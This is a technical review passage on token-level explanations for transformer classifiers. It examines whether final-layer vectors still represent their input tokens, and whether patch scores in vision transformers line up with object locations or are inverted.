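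Their correction is a small network that converts the CLS vector and a word's vector into two shorter vectors with 64 numbers each. The cosine between the shorter vectors is the word's importance. During training, the target is the score f that LIME or SHAP gave the word, and the loss is

loss = α × |f| × |cosine − f|

where α is a constant. The factor |f| makes the network concentrate on words with large positive or negative scores. It also means that a word with a target of exactly 0 produces no loss, even if the network gives it a cosine of 0.9. Training therefore does little to prevent one of the main errors of plain similarity, which is a high score for a word with no effect.

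The trained network often agreed with its targets. In an emotion classifier, PLEX and LIME chose the same top word for nearly 80% of texts. Their top two words overlapped by 55% and their top three by around 50%. The overlap rose again for longer lists, but it must reach 100% once a list includes every word. In a depression classifier, PLEX and SHAP agreed on the sign of the score for over 75% of all words, 91% of words with an absolute score of at least 0.01, and 98% of those with at least 0.05. Rahulamathavan and colleagues report overall agreement of more than 92%, but that figure is a poor guide to how often PLEX finds the same few important words.

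LIME and SHAP supplied the training targets, so agreement with them shows how well the network learned to imitate them but is not independent evidence that the scores are correct. A removal test provides better evidence because it measures how the classifier's accuracy changes when words are removed. When Rahulamathavan and colleagues removed the top one to four words, accuracy fell about as much with PLEX as with LIME and SHAP on four tasks, and PLEX sometimes did better, for instance on texts expressing anger or surprise. They did not run this test with the uncorrected distances, so it does not show how much the training added.

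PLEX took 0.52 seconds to explain a short sentence from the emotion classifier, while LIME or SHAP took 5.67 seconds with 256 altered versions of the text. For sentences of about 30 words and 8,192 altered versions, PLEX took 0.55 seconds and LIME or SHAP took 113. Before PLEX could be used, collecting LIME scores took about an hour, or three hours for SHAP scores, and training the network took another six. With LIME scores, the time saved would match the preparation time after about 4,900 explanations of short sentences or 220 of long ones.

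PLEX replaces the influence assumption with a prediction of what LIME or SHAP would have found. This prediction may fail on texts unlike those in the training set, and the failure could not be detected from the score, because PLEX does not rerun the classifier. PLEX also still credits each hidden vector to the word at its position. If the effect of "not" shows up mainly in the vector at "good", the network has to infer the importance of "not" from what remains in the vector at "not".

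## Whether a final-layer vector still stands for its input token

The same-position score, the head reading and NormXLogit all rely on the position assumption, which is that tokens keep their identity through the layers, so a final-layer vector still stands for the input token at its position. Researchers have tested this by trying to identify each token from its hidden vector, and by measuring how much of the vector comes from that token. The two tests can lead to very different conclusions about the same model.

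### Recovering tokens from BERT's hidden vectors

Brunner and colleagues passed 408 sentence pairs through the lower-case base version of BERT, without fine-tuning, and recorded the hidden vector at every position after each of the 12 layers. They count a hidden vector as identifiable if a nearest-neighbour search over the input vectors of the same text returns the one at its own position. The simplest search uses the hidden vector unchanged. Other versions first transform it with a linear map or a small neural network trained on other texts.

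The direct search worked well up to layer 4, after which its success rate fell steadily towards the final layer. With the linear map, a search by cosine still identified 93% of tokens after the last layer, which shows that most final vectors contain enough information to identify their own token. But the same-position score uses no map, so the direct search is the closer test of it.

The way the vectors encode token identity also changed with depth. A linear map trained on vectors from layer 1 identified fewer than 70% of tokens at layers 11 and 12. A map trained on layer 12 identified 94% of tokens at that layer and an even higher percentage at most earlier layers. These results suggest that BERT encodes a token's identity differently at the input and the final layer, whereas taking the cosine between h_i and e_i without any map relies on the encoding being the same.

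Cosine similarity identified more tokens than Euclidean distance did, which led Brunner and colleagues to conjecture that BERT stores a token's identity mainly in its vector's direction. For example, suppose one token's input vector is (1, 0), another's is (3, 3), and the layers turn the first vector into (5, 1). The result is closer to the wrong token by Euclidean distance (2.83 compared with 4.12) but closer to the right one by cosine similarity (0.98 compared with 0.83), because the layers changed the vector's length much more than its direction. Brunner and colleagues' finding supports using cosine similarity rather than Euclidean distance, at least when the candidates are the tokens of one text.

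The test was easier than it may appear, because the search covered only the tokens of one text. The input vectors also included BERT's position vectors, so a hidden vector could match the right input by retaining information about position, even if it had lost the word's identity. Brunner and colleagues doubt that this explains their result, because an earlier study had found that BERT discards much of its information about position after layer 3. Their argument is reasonable, but searching the token embeddings without the position vectors would have settled the question more directly.

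### How much of a vector comes from its own token

A vector can identify its token without consisting mostly of that token's material. To measure the latter, Brunner and colleagues introduced Hidden Token Attribution, which calculates how sensitive a hidden vector is to small changes in each input vector. If h_j is the vector at position j after a given layer and x_i is the input vector at position i, then

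share of token i in h_j = ‖∂h_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_j/∂x_k‖

The shares of all the tokens in the text add up to one. The table gives a token's median share of the vector at its own position, and the percentage of positions where another token had a larger share.

| After layer | Median share of the position's own token | Positions where another token had a larger share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0% |
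| 6 | 14.4% | 18% |
| 12 | 10.7% | 30% |

Even after one layer, more than two thirds of a typical vector's sensitivity was to other tokens. A share of 10.7% is still substantial, because in a text of 58 tokens, the average length, equal shares would be 1.7% each. Most of the influence from other tokens came from nearby words, so in "not good" the vector at "good" would probably depend a good deal on "not".

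After the last layer, another token contributed more than the input token to 30% of vectors, and the search with a learned map failed to identify the input token for about 7%. At least 23% of tokens were therefore identifiable even though another token had contributed more to the vector. At every layer, larger contributions from another token were more common than failed identifications.

A small example shows how this can happen. Let the input vectors be (1, 0) for "dull" and (0, 1) for "film", and suppose that the layers mix them as follows:

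vector at "dull" = 0.4 × dull + 0.6 × film = (0.4, 0.6)

vector at "film" = 0.1 × dull + 0.9 × film = (0.1, 0.9)

The word "film" contributes more to both vectors, and a direct search by cosine labels both of them "film". But the two mixtures differ, so a linear map can separate them. The map from (a, b) to (3a − b/3, 4b/3 − 2a) sends (0.4, 0.6) to (1, 0) and (0.1, 0.9) to (0, 1), so it recovers both words perfectly. Crediting the whole vector at "dull" to the word "dull" would identify the right word for that position, even though most of the vector came from "film".

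Measurements of single attention blocks seem to point the other way. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, summarise the mixing at a position in one block with a context-mixing ratio:

r = ‖part from other positions‖ / (‖part from other positions‖ + ‖part from its own position‖)

On Wikipedia text, the ratio averaged 18.8% in BERT-base and 16.2% in RoBERTa-base. In BERT, it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3%. Calculated from attention weights alone, the averages would have been about 97% and 96%, because that calculation leaves out the skip connection, which adds much longer vectors than attention does.

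These results differ from Brunner's partly because the two measures add up the influence of other tokens differently. Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from the other positions and then measure the length of the sum, which is shorter when the vectors point in different directions. Brunner and colleagues measure each token's influence separately and then add the lengths, so direction makes no difference. Suppose a token contributes a vector of length 1 to its own position, and 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 0.04. Adding the lengths gives 2.28 for the other tokens, which is 70% of the total, so the position appears to be mostly context. If the 57 small vectors are perpendicular to each other, their sum has a length of only 0.30, and the mixing ratio is 0.30/1.30, or 23%, so the position appears to be mostly the original token. Brunner's measure, Hidden Token Attribution,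 also covers the feed-forward blocks and the effect of each input on the attention weights, which the mixing ratio leaves out.

The other reason is that the mixing ratio describes only one block, and small losses compound over BERT's 12 layers. If each layer kept 82% of a token's own material, about 9% would remain at the end. Brunner and colleagues found a similar 10.7% after the last layer, but the match is partly coincidence, because the same rule would leave 82% after one layer, where they found 30.6%.

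The effects of real layers may not multiply in this way. A position may get back some of its own information from neighbours that absorbed it in an earlier layer, and the feed-forward blocks may strengthen or erase what remains of the token. The calculation shows only that light mixing in each block is compatible with heavy mixing overall. Kobayashi and colleagues describe their low ratios as consistent with Brunner's finding that tokens stay identifiable. The low ratios reasonably explain why identity fades slowly, but they do not establish how much of a token remains in its final vector.

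### What training rewards at each position

A model's training objective also affects whether a final-layer vector still identifies its input token. In *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019) trained the same architecture on the same data for different tasks. One model learned to predict the next word, as decoders do, and another to fill in missing words, as BERT does. They estimated the mutual information between the hidden vectors and the input tokens, which measures how much knowing the vector reduces uncertainty about the token.

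In the next-word model, information about the input token declined with depth. In the missing-word model, it declined at first but recovered in the top two layers. Steady dilution of the token from layer to layer cannot explain this recovery. Voita and colleagues infer that the extra information comes from the surrounding words.

BERT's training suggests why. BERT learns to predict the original word at selected positions, where the input contains a mask, a random word, or the original word. If training replaces "dull" with "table" in "The film was dull", the model has to predict "dull" at that position. When Voita and colleagues examined only positions with a random replacement, information about the input token fell with depth, while information about the correct word rose.

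In ordinary text, BERT usually predicts the input word itself, so a final vector can resemble its token for two reasons. The vector may have kept the token's information, or the model may have predicted the token from context. A high same-position score could therefore partly measure how predictable a word is. If so, the score could be highest for words that add little information because the rest of the text implies them.

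The conflict is sharper in decoders. The skip connections start from the token at position i, but the model is trained to predict the token at i + 1 from the final vector at that position. The most direct published test of the same-position score in decoders is *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift* (Lys, Gripon and colleagues, 2026), which tracks the shift from the current token to the next by measuring the cosine between the hidden vector at each layer and the embeddings of both tokens.

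The examples come from a passage about the Fourier transform that contains the words "musical chord into". In Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer decoder, the token that best matched the vector at "chord" was "chord" up to layer 9, "chords" at layer 10, the token "itself" from layers 11 to 17, and "into", the next word in the passage, from layer 18 to the end. The vector at "musical" still matched "musical" at layer 20, so vectors in the same sentence can stop matching their input tokens at different depths.

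Across 1,000 Wikipedia sequences, the switch in Gemma-2-2B occurred around layer 17. Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed similar transitions at other depths. By the final layer, the vector at a position in these models generally resembles the next token more than the input token at that position. A high same-position score may simply mean that the model predicts the same word, or a similar one, next.

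Lys and colleagues also trained small GPT-2-style models that could learn to weaken one of their skip connections. The models did so near the end of the network, and their next-word accuracy rose slightly, for example from 28.46% to 28.75% on Wikipedia text. This small gain fits the idea that the leftover trace of the input token is of little use for predicting the next one.

High similarity between adjacent layers does not show that a token's final vector resembles its input embedding, because small changes can add up. If each of 30 layers turned a vector by 3 degrees in the same direction, the cosine would be 0.999 between adjacent layers and 0 between the first and last vectors. *OrthoRank* (2025) reports that in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, a token's hidden vectors had high cosine similarity between adjacent layers but not between an early layer and the final layer. In the same models,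 most tokens' vectors gradually moved towards that of a "sink" token, which receives a large share of the attention and barely changes direction itself. This movement would give the final vectors a shared direction, which can distort their cosines with every embedding.

*TIDE* (2026) notes that many current decoders supply position information at every attention layer but supply the token itself only once, through the embedding table, which makes such losses possible. When a Llama model of about 1 billion parameters processed sentences that were identical except for one token, the hidden vectors for some pairs of tokens came close together. *TIDE* proposes adding a separate component that supplies each token's identity to every layer. Standard models lack this component, so any information about the token in the final vector must have survived every layer or been reconstructed from context.

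### A BERT classifier trained on film reviews

Explanations are usually for models fine-tuned for a task, and fine-tuning can change the last layers most. Conti and colleagues applied the nearest-token reading, with no learned map, to a 12-layer BERT classifier fine-tuned on IMDB film reviews. In a negative review containing "should be ashamed of himself", the token closest to the vector for "ashamed" was "ashamed" itself from the embedding stage through layer 9. The table shows the later layers. SEP is a special token that BERT places at the end of a text.

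| After layer | Five closest tokens to the vector at "ashamed" |
|---|---|
| 9 | ashamed, SEP, shame, embarrassed, bad |
| 10 | SEP, ashamed, shame, poor, embarrassed |
| 11 | SEP, CLS, later, is, and |
| 12 | SEP, 2005, courses, 1985, productive |

By layer 11, neither "ashamed" nor any word with a similar meaning is among the five closest tokens. Across the whole review, a few final-layer vectors near the start, such as those for "someone" and "please", are still closest to their own input tokens. At most positions, though, the closest token is CLS, SEP, "planned" or "scenery", even though scenery doesn't come up in the review.

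These results are the most damaging published evidence against the same-position score in a classifier, because they make the same comparison as the score in the kind of model it is meant to explain. But they cover one model and one task, and the detailed readings come from one review shown in the paper. Conti and colleagues do not report how often tokens matched themselves over the whole dataset, so there is no rate to compare with Brunner's 93%. Their search was also much harder than Brunner's, because a token that is no longer the closest in the whole vocabulary may still be the closest in its sentence.

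In a second experiment, Conti and colleagues replaced single tokens in 500 reviews with their closest neighbours in the embedding table and measured how far the hidden vectors moved. The distance grew with depth but fell in the last layer. They attribute the fall to fine-tuning, which adapts the last layer to the classification task. This is plausible because the classifier's head uses only the final vector at CLS, so fine-tuning does not directly train the final vectors at other positions to stay informative. The same is true of the final-layer patch vectors in some image classifiers.

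A test by Brunner and colleagues is partly relevant to this explanation. They fine-tuned BERT on two tasks, judging whether sentences are paraphrases and whether they are grammatical, and tried to match each final vector to the vector one layer below it. Fine-tuning made matching by Euclidean distance much less successful but had little effect on matching by cosine. If the film-review model behaves similarly, its last layer alone does not explain the loss of identity. The "ashamed" example is consistent with this, since the word was already missing from the five closest tokens at layer 11.

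More recently, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) reported in *LLMs Explain't* that the cosine between a token's hidden vector and its original embedding had "dropped substantially" by the middle layers. This agrees in direction with the other studies. The paper does not name the model measured or give figures for the drop, so readers cannot tell whether the cosine fell to 0.5 or to 0.05, or whether it fell equally for all tokens.

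Abdelhalim and colleagues conclude that vectors in the deeper layers no longer correspond cleanly to individual tokens. A fall in cosine similarity is not enough to establish that, because in Brunner's work a linear map could still identify most of the tokens even though direct search got worse with depth. The fall does count against the plain score, which depends on the cosine and not on what a map could extract from the vector.

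### Why recoverable text does not rescue the score

Recent mathematical results may seem to support the position assumption. In *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts to a decoder produce different final vectors at the last token, with probability one over the random choice of the model's starting weights. The theorem covers prompts up to any fixed length and holds after any finite number of gradient descent steps, under mild conditions such as smooth activation functions.

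The proof treats the squared distance between the final vectors of two different prompts as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, so the distance is either zero for every choice of weights or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in it. A single choice of weights that gives the prompts different final vectors rules out the first possibility. For example, one can set an attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first token where the prompts differ. The last step shows that gradient descent cannot move randomly drawn weights into that small set.

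Consistent with the theorem, Nikolaou and colleagues found no identical pairs in about 5 billion comparisons between the final vectors of different prompts in six language models. This means the input remains recoverable in principle, which they take as a sound basis for interpretability research.

A final vector can identify its input token even when its cosine with that token's embedding is low. Suppose a model rotates every token's vector by 90 degrees, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, 1) and (0, 1) becomes (−1, 0). The final vectors all differ, so anyone who knows the rotation can recover every token. The same-position score is still 0 for both tokens, because a high cosine requires the final vector to point in roughly its original direction.

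The theorem does not support attributing the vector to the token at its own position either. In "The film was dull", the final vector at "dull" almost surely identifies all four words, because changing any of them would have changed the vector. This is true of important and unimportant words alike, so it cannot be used to rank them by importance. For example, replacing "The" with "This" would almost surely alter the vector even if the predicted sentiment stayed the same.

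Methods that recover the input text do much more than compute a cosine. Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm, SIPIT, needs the hidden vectors at all positions of one layer. It starts at the first position and runs candidate tokens through the model until one reproduces the observed vector, then keeps that token and moves to the next position. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, it recovered every token from GPT-2's hidden vectors, taking 28 seconds per prompt on average. Recovery from the last position's vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method for it to future work.

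In practice, recovery is more reliable when the vectors are farther apart. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no identical vectors for different prompts in Llama 3 and Qwen models, either at full precision or after rounding the vectors to 8 bits. At 4 bits, a few prompts produced identical vectors, mostly in the deeper layers. When the prompts were longer, the most similar pairs of vectors were also closer together relative to the number of tokens in which the prompts differed. A word in a long review may therefore have a unique but very small effect on the vector.

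To recover input text from the final layer of GPT-2, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, start with an artificial input vector at each position and adjust it until the model's final vector matches the observed one. They then look for real tokens whose embeddings are close to the adjusted vector and check those candidates by running the model. On 10-token prompts, the method recovered 66.9% of texts perfectly with its standard settings, and 97.5% with twice as many adjustment steps and five times as many candidates.

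The method compares a vector with the embedding table only after the adjustment has in effect undone the model's computation, so both vectors are inputs. A same-position score skips the adjustment and compares an output with an input. The adjustment makes the embedding table a suitable reference, but it requires more computation. The method took between 15 and 28 seconds per token in these two settings, whereas a cosine takes a tiny fraction of a second.

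Słowikowski and Majewski also found that a distance based on absolute differences ranked the correct token higher than cosine did, so cosine is not always the best way to identify a token. This is consistent with Brunner and colleagues' result in favour of cosine, because they compared cosine with Euclidean distance and applied both to hidden vectors.

The method recovered words with more content almost perfectly and had the most trouble with common function words, whose embeddings lie in crowded parts of the table. Crowding is a simpler explanation for this difference than the idea that final vectors preserve important words best. A rare word with few close neighbours is easier to identify than "of", whether or not it affects the prediction.

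### Comparing with words in context

If a hidden vector has moved away from the embedding table, it may be better to compare it with the hidden vectors of words in real sentences. *LATENTLENS* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) runs about 3 million image captions through a language model and stores the words' vectors at several layers. To interpret a new vector, it finds the stored vectors with the highest cosine similarity and uses their words and sentences as descriptions. Comparison with the embedding table can only return a token such as "clocks", but this method can also return its context, such as "stone tower with gold clocks".

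The method was tested on vision-language models, which convert patches of an image into vectors and feed them to a language model. GPT-5 judged whether any of the five best descriptions fitted the image, and its judgments agreed substantially with human ones. Across 15 models and all the layers tested, it rated an average of 68% of patch vectors interpretable with the new method, compared with 32% with the nearest-token reading and 24% with the logit lens, which applies the unembedding matrix to hidden vectors.

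The gap suggests that a vector's cosine with the input embeddings is often low because they are a poor reference, not because the vector lacks information. In several models, even patch vectors that had just entered the network were closest to word vectors from around layers 8 to 16. Likewise, a low same-position score at "dull" cannot show that the final vector has lost the word. The score might be higher if that vector were compared with final vectors of "dull" from other reviews.

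In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues added a finding that may help explain the strange readings from the film-review classifier. Their method had done much worse at some depths in three models. They traced this to "hub neighbours", a few stored vectors that were the closest match for most patches whatever the image showed. Subtracting each coordinate's average and dividing by its standard deviation removed the problem, and the share of interpretable vectors then stayed between roughly 50% and 80% in all layers. "Scenery", which was the closest token at many positions in the review, may be a hub of the same kind. If so, some of those final vectors may contain more about their own words than the raw cosines suggest.

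The experiments do not show that a hidden vector represents the content at its own position. The judge could accept a description of something elsewhere in the image, so a patch of sky could count as interpretable because its vector matched "tower". The patch vectors also changed very little from layer to layer, unlike the word vectors that Lys and colleagues tracked through decoders. Krojer and colleagues did not test whether the content they found affects the text the models generate.

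## Whether training makes final-layer tokens match the evidence at their positions

A final vector can identify its own token and still be a poor measure of what that token contributed. The head reading works only if the head's result at each position matches the evidence that the input supplied there. This is hard to check in text because nobody knows beforehand which words a classifier depends on. It is easier to check in photographs. If a model labels a photo "elephant", the evidence is probably where the elephant is, and a person can outline the elephant without using the model.

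### Image patches as tokens

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into equal squares, called patches, and treats each patch as a token. ViT-B/16, a base-size model with patches 16 pixels wide, cuts a 224 × 224 pixel image into 14 × 14 = 196 patches. The model converts each patch's pixels into a vector with a learned matrix and adds a position vector. It also adds a CLS token to the sequence, as BERT does. After the last layer, the head computes one logit per class from the vector at CLS.

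Researchers score a patch for "elephant" by applying the same head to the patch's vector and taking the "elephant" logit. CLIP, a 2021 model that matches images with captions, has no class head. It projects the CLS vector into a space that images share with captions, so researchers project the patch's vector the same way and take its cosine similarity with the vector for a caption such as "a photo of an elephant".

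Both scores are head readings, and neither uses input embeddings, although the CLIP score is a cosine similarity. The results therefore bear on whether final-layer tokens match the evidence at their positions, but not on whether final-layer representations can be compared with input embeddings.

*Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2023) made an early case for reading patches this way. In the last layer of ViT-B/32, the correct class had the highest logit at 60.7% of patches, although training had applied the classification head only to CLS. Blocking attention between patches reduced the share to 0.12%, about chance for 1,000 classes, so a patch's class prediction depends heavily on information from other patches. The correct class ranked first only somewhat more often at patches on the object (71.9%) than at patches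 around it (56.2%).

### How often the object outscores its background

Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, measured how well such readings match the object's location in dozens of trained models. For each image they average the score for the correct class over the patches on the object (S_obj) and over all other patches (S_bg). Their measure is

A = share of images in which S_obj > S_bg

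Suppose two patches on a cat have "cat" logits of 5 and 3, and two background patches have 1 and 2. The average is 4 for the cat and 1.5 for the background, so this image counts towards A. Schaffer and colleagues call a model aligned if A is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and unexplainable in between.

For most models, they report A at the second-to-last layer because of the training signal. They also report it at the last layer, which final-layer scores use. The table shows selected values, with accuracy on the same images.

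| Model | A, second-to-last layer | A, last layer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 98.4% | 93.8% | 91.2% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 95.6% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% | 2.2% | 90.6% |
| ViT-B/16, sharpness-aware training | 6.4% | 11.2% | 92.4% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with registers | – | 41.1% | 93.2% |
| CLIP-B/16 | 2.0% | 14.3% | – |
| SigLIP-B/32 | 22.5% | 14.6% | – |

Of the 25 classifiers, 19 were aligned, four were inverted and two were unexplainable. The inverted ones still performed reasonably well. Sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that seeks weights where small changes have little effect on the loss, produced an inverted ViT-B/16 with slightly higher accuracy than the aligned one. DeiT-S and DeiT-B, two sizes of model from the same family, fall at opposite ends of the scale.

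All the contrastive models, which learn like CLIP by matching images with captions, were inverted. In a photo of a cat, the patches around the cat usually resembled the text "a photo of a cat" more than the patches on the cat did. Schaffer and colleagues suspected CLIP's loss function, which scores each image's caption against the other captions in the batch. But a SigLIP model they trained, whose loss scores each image-caption pair separately, was also inverted.

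Because logits depend on vector length, long vectors on the object could produce low scores when the logits are negative. Schaffer and colleagues ruled this out by repeating the test on the four inverted classifiers, using the cosine between each patch vector and the class's weight vector instead of the logit. A rose only from 6.4% to 8.4% for the ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training, and fell from 1.4% to 1.3% for DeiT-S.

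A has two weaknesses as a summary. It counts an image the same whether the object wins narrowly or by a wide margin, and a value near 50% can mean either that the scores ignore the object or that they are aligned for some classes and inverted for others. Results differed by class in DINOv2-L/14 without registers (extra tokens with no patch of their own). At its second-to-last layer, scores were inverted for images of animals and unexplainable for other images. At its last layer, they were unexplainable for animals and aligned for other images.

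### Experiments with planted objects

Models that differ in A also differ in their data, size and training method, so Schaffer and colleagues built artificial images so they could control the conditions. Each image was 20 by 20 pixels of random noise with an 8-by-8 object at a random position. They trained small 12-layer transformers on these images, either to classify the object or to match it with a paired vector that served as a caption.

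The ratio of the object's variation to the noise had the strongest influence. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the noise was stronger than the object's variation, inverted when it was weaker, and unexplainable when the two were similar. The contrastive models tended to be inverted at both extremes of the ratio and aligned when the two were similar.

These were only tendencies. In some settings, three training runs that differed only in their random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Models trained on the same task also performed similarly, and nearly all the classifiers reached close to 100% accuracy at the noise levels where the regimes were clearest. A user therefore can't infer the regime from the architecture, task or accuracy, and would have to measure it for each trained model.

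### One optimal rule with different maps

Schaffer and colleagues also prove that an optimal classifier can have any of the three kinds of map. Their toy images are rows of N numbers. One randomly chosen position holds an object, whose value follows a normal distribution that depends on its class, and the other positions hold background noise. For a value z, let L_i(z) be its probability density under an object of class i divided by its density under the background. Since the object could be anywhere, the best possible classifier adds up this evidence over all positions:

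probability of class i ∝ π_i × Σ_n L_i(z_n)

where π_i is how common the class is.

A transformer with one attention layer can compute this rule exactly. Suppose an image has three patches and belongs to one of two equally common classes, "cat" and "dog", whose values vary as much as the background's. The evidence for "cat" is 6 at the object and 1 at each of the two background patches, a total of 8, and the evidence for "dog" totals 2. The correct probability of "cat" is then 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8.

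Each patch vector starts with its own evidence for "cat" in one coordinate, and CLS starts with 0 there. Attention weighs all tokens equally, and its value matrix multiplies their sum by a constant that depends on a number α. Every position therefore receives the same addition, 8α. After the skip connection, the "cat" coordinate is

CLS: 8α

object patch: 6 + 8α

each background patch: 1 + 8α

The head divides this coordinate by α, takes the logarithm, and adds a constant, which can be left out because it is the same for both classes here.

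| α | "Cat" logit at CLS | At the object | At each background patch | Map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | log 8 = 2.08 | log 14 = 2.64 | log 9 = 2.20 | Aligned |
| −1 | log 8 = 2.08 | log 2 = 0.69 | log 7 = 1.95 | Inverted |
| 100 | log 8 = 2.08 | log 8.06 = 2.09 | log 8.01 = 2.08 | Almost flat |

The output and training loss are identical in all three rows. With α = −1, attention adds the total to CLS with a minus sign, and the head reverses the sign. At the object's position, the skip connection keeps the patch's own evidence with a plus sign, so the same head subtracts that evidence.

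The theorem shows that the object scores higher than the background on average when α is above 0, and lower when α is −1 or less. It excludes values between −1 and 0 because they can require the logarithm of a negative number. Of any two patches, the one with more evidence scores higher if α is positive and lower if α is negative. The result holds only on average because a patch of noise sometimes has more evidence for a cat than a patch of the cat does, although the object has more evidence on average.

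Ordinary classifiers have linear heads with no logarithm. Removing the logarithm from this model gives scores of 8 at CLS, 2 at the object and 7 at each background patch when α = −1, so the map stays inverted. The model still picks the best class but no longer gives exact probabilities.

Anyone who knew α could add 8 to the object patch's −2 and recover its 6, so the inverted map does not come from lost information.

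The proof shows that inverted solutions exist, but it doesn't show that training is likely to find them. It uses one attention layer with equal weights, and its vectors need more dimensions than there are classes, a condition many real models don't meet. Schaffer and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot use the proof to predict the regime of any real model.

### What the loss leaves free

In a classifier that uses only the final CLS vector, changing a final patch vector doesn't change the prediction, so the gradient of the loss with respect to that patch vector is zero. *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) makes the same observation about CLIP and uses it to explain why CLIP's patch vectors are weak at matching local content.

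Training still affects these vectors indirectly, because it adjusts the last layer's weights to suit CLS and the same weights apply at every position. The vectors one layer earlier do receive a gradient, which is why Schaffer and colleagues usually measured A there. But that gradient only trains them to be useful to the last layer, not to give the right class when the head is applied to them directly.

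All 43 models that Schaffer and colleagues measured at both layers stayed in the same regime, so in practice the last layer did not behave at random. This is probably because the skip connection carries most of each vector through.

Training the final patch vectors through their average does not guarantee that each one matches the evidence at its position, because the average constrains only their total, not which patches supply it. DINOv2's head reads this average along with CLS, yet both large versions were unexplainable at the last layer. Vilas and colleagues tested a ViT whose head reads only the average of the patches, and the correct class ranked first at 52.1% of its patches, the lowest rate among their seven models.

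The same reasoning should apply to text classifiers that read only CLS, although this is an inference, since Schaffer and colleagues tested only image encoders. *Improving BERT with Syntax-aware Local Attention* (2020) gives the standard formulas for two kinds of task:

label of a sentence: softmax(W_c h_CLS + b_c)

label of word i: softmax(W_t h_i + b_t)

A sentiment classifier receives a training signal only at CLS, while a model that labels each word, for instance to find names, receives one at every position. Fine-tuning drops BERT's original task of predicting missing words (*Dive into Deep Learning*, 2021). That task gives BERT informative word vectors to start from, unlike a ViT trained only on class labels, but no training signal directly relates those vectors to the new logit for "negative".

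The evidence from text is mixed. The film-review classifier loses word identity in its last layers, which fits the inference, but LogAt's success in removal tests suggests that the classifiers tested there were mostly aligned. Language models differ because their training applies the head at every text position. Image patches can also decode to fitting words inside a language model that accepts images. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), patches on a plate decoded to "plate", "white" and "round" from the middle layers on.

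### Whether inversion is a defect

Earlier work on CLIP treated inverted maps as a fault. *Exploring Visual Interpretability for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2022) called them "erroneous". In *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023), Li, Wang and colleagues attributed the fault to attention that links patches with unrelated content, which they said happens because individual patches receive no training signal.

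Their repair needs no retraining. It adds a second path through the later layers, which skips the feed-forward blocks and has each patch attend to patches with similar value vectors. They measured contrast as the average score on the object minus the average on the background, on a scale from −100 to 100. For CLIP-B/16 on one dataset, the repair raised the contrast from −16.7 to 31.2. CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects in an image stayed at 47.09 because the original path still produced the answer. The repaired map is therefore useful for finding objects, but the prediction does not depend on the computation it describes.

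The classifiers and the planted-object experiments support the view that inversion occurs because the loss does not determine the map, rather than because of a defect in how a model recognises objects. If this view is right, accuracy should be similar in every regime, and the regime should vary between equally good training runs. A recognition defect should make inverted models less accurate, and more training should reduce the problem. Twenty-nine CLIP-style models trained on between 80 million and 2 billion images were all inverted, which also supports the first explanation.

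Schaffer and colleagues add that larger datasets and longer training strengthen the inversion, but their last-layer figures do not support this. For the base model with 16-pixel patches, trained on a dataset of 2 billion images, A increased from 4.4% after 3 billion training samples to 15.2% after 34 billion.

Inverted patches also keep useful information about the object. In *CLIP Tricks You*, Lee and Choi (2026) ranked CLIP's 576 patches by similarity to a phrase such as "the player wearing green cleats" and found the patches on the named object near the bottom. When they kept only a third of the patches, choosing the *least* similar ones and some that supplied context, a model that outlines the named object retained about 90% of its performance. *AnchorPrune* (2026) isolates the effect of the ranking's direction. With 32 patches left, reversing the similarity ranking raised the score from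 74.2 to 85.3 on a test of whether named objects are present.

If training leaves open whether final-layer tokens match the evidence at their positions, that does not explain why every contrastive model came out inverted. Lee and Choi suggest that CLIP's loss pulls patches towards the caption in proportion to how much CLS attends to them, so object patches are pulled less if CLS attends mostly to the background. But most label-trained ViTs also learn only through CLS, and they are aligned by Schaffer's measure, so something else about the task or the data must contribute.

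Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, attribute mismatches between final-layer tokens and the evidence at their positions to "lazy aggregation", in which many background patches take on information about the object early in training and CLS collects it from them. When they scored patches by cosine similarity with the CLS vector, the top patch fell inside the object's box in 42.7% of images for a label-trained ViT, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional network. The ViT's result is less favourable than the A of most label-trained ViTs, perhaps partly because the cosine, unlike the class logit, also reflects content unrelated to the class.

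Shi and colleagues also changed the training so that CLS draws on a selected set of patches. In a CLIP-style model, this raised the share of top patches inside the box from 39.8% to 50.1%, and in a related comparison accuracy rose slightly, from 55.8% to 56.2%. A cruder method, limiting attention to nearby patches in every layer of a small ViT, raised the share from 50.1% to 59.8% but cut accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. Training can therefore place more top patches inside the box without reducing accuracy, though it improves accuracy very little.

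### Location as a stand-in for evidence

All these measures treat the object's outline as the right answer, but a classifier may also use the surroundings. When Vilas and colleagues removed every patch on the object from the input, the correct class still ranked first at 38.7% of the remaining patches, down from 56.2%. The model had learned which backgrounds go with which classes. If it recognises a camel partly by the desert, a high score on the sand may be accurate, but A would count it as an error.

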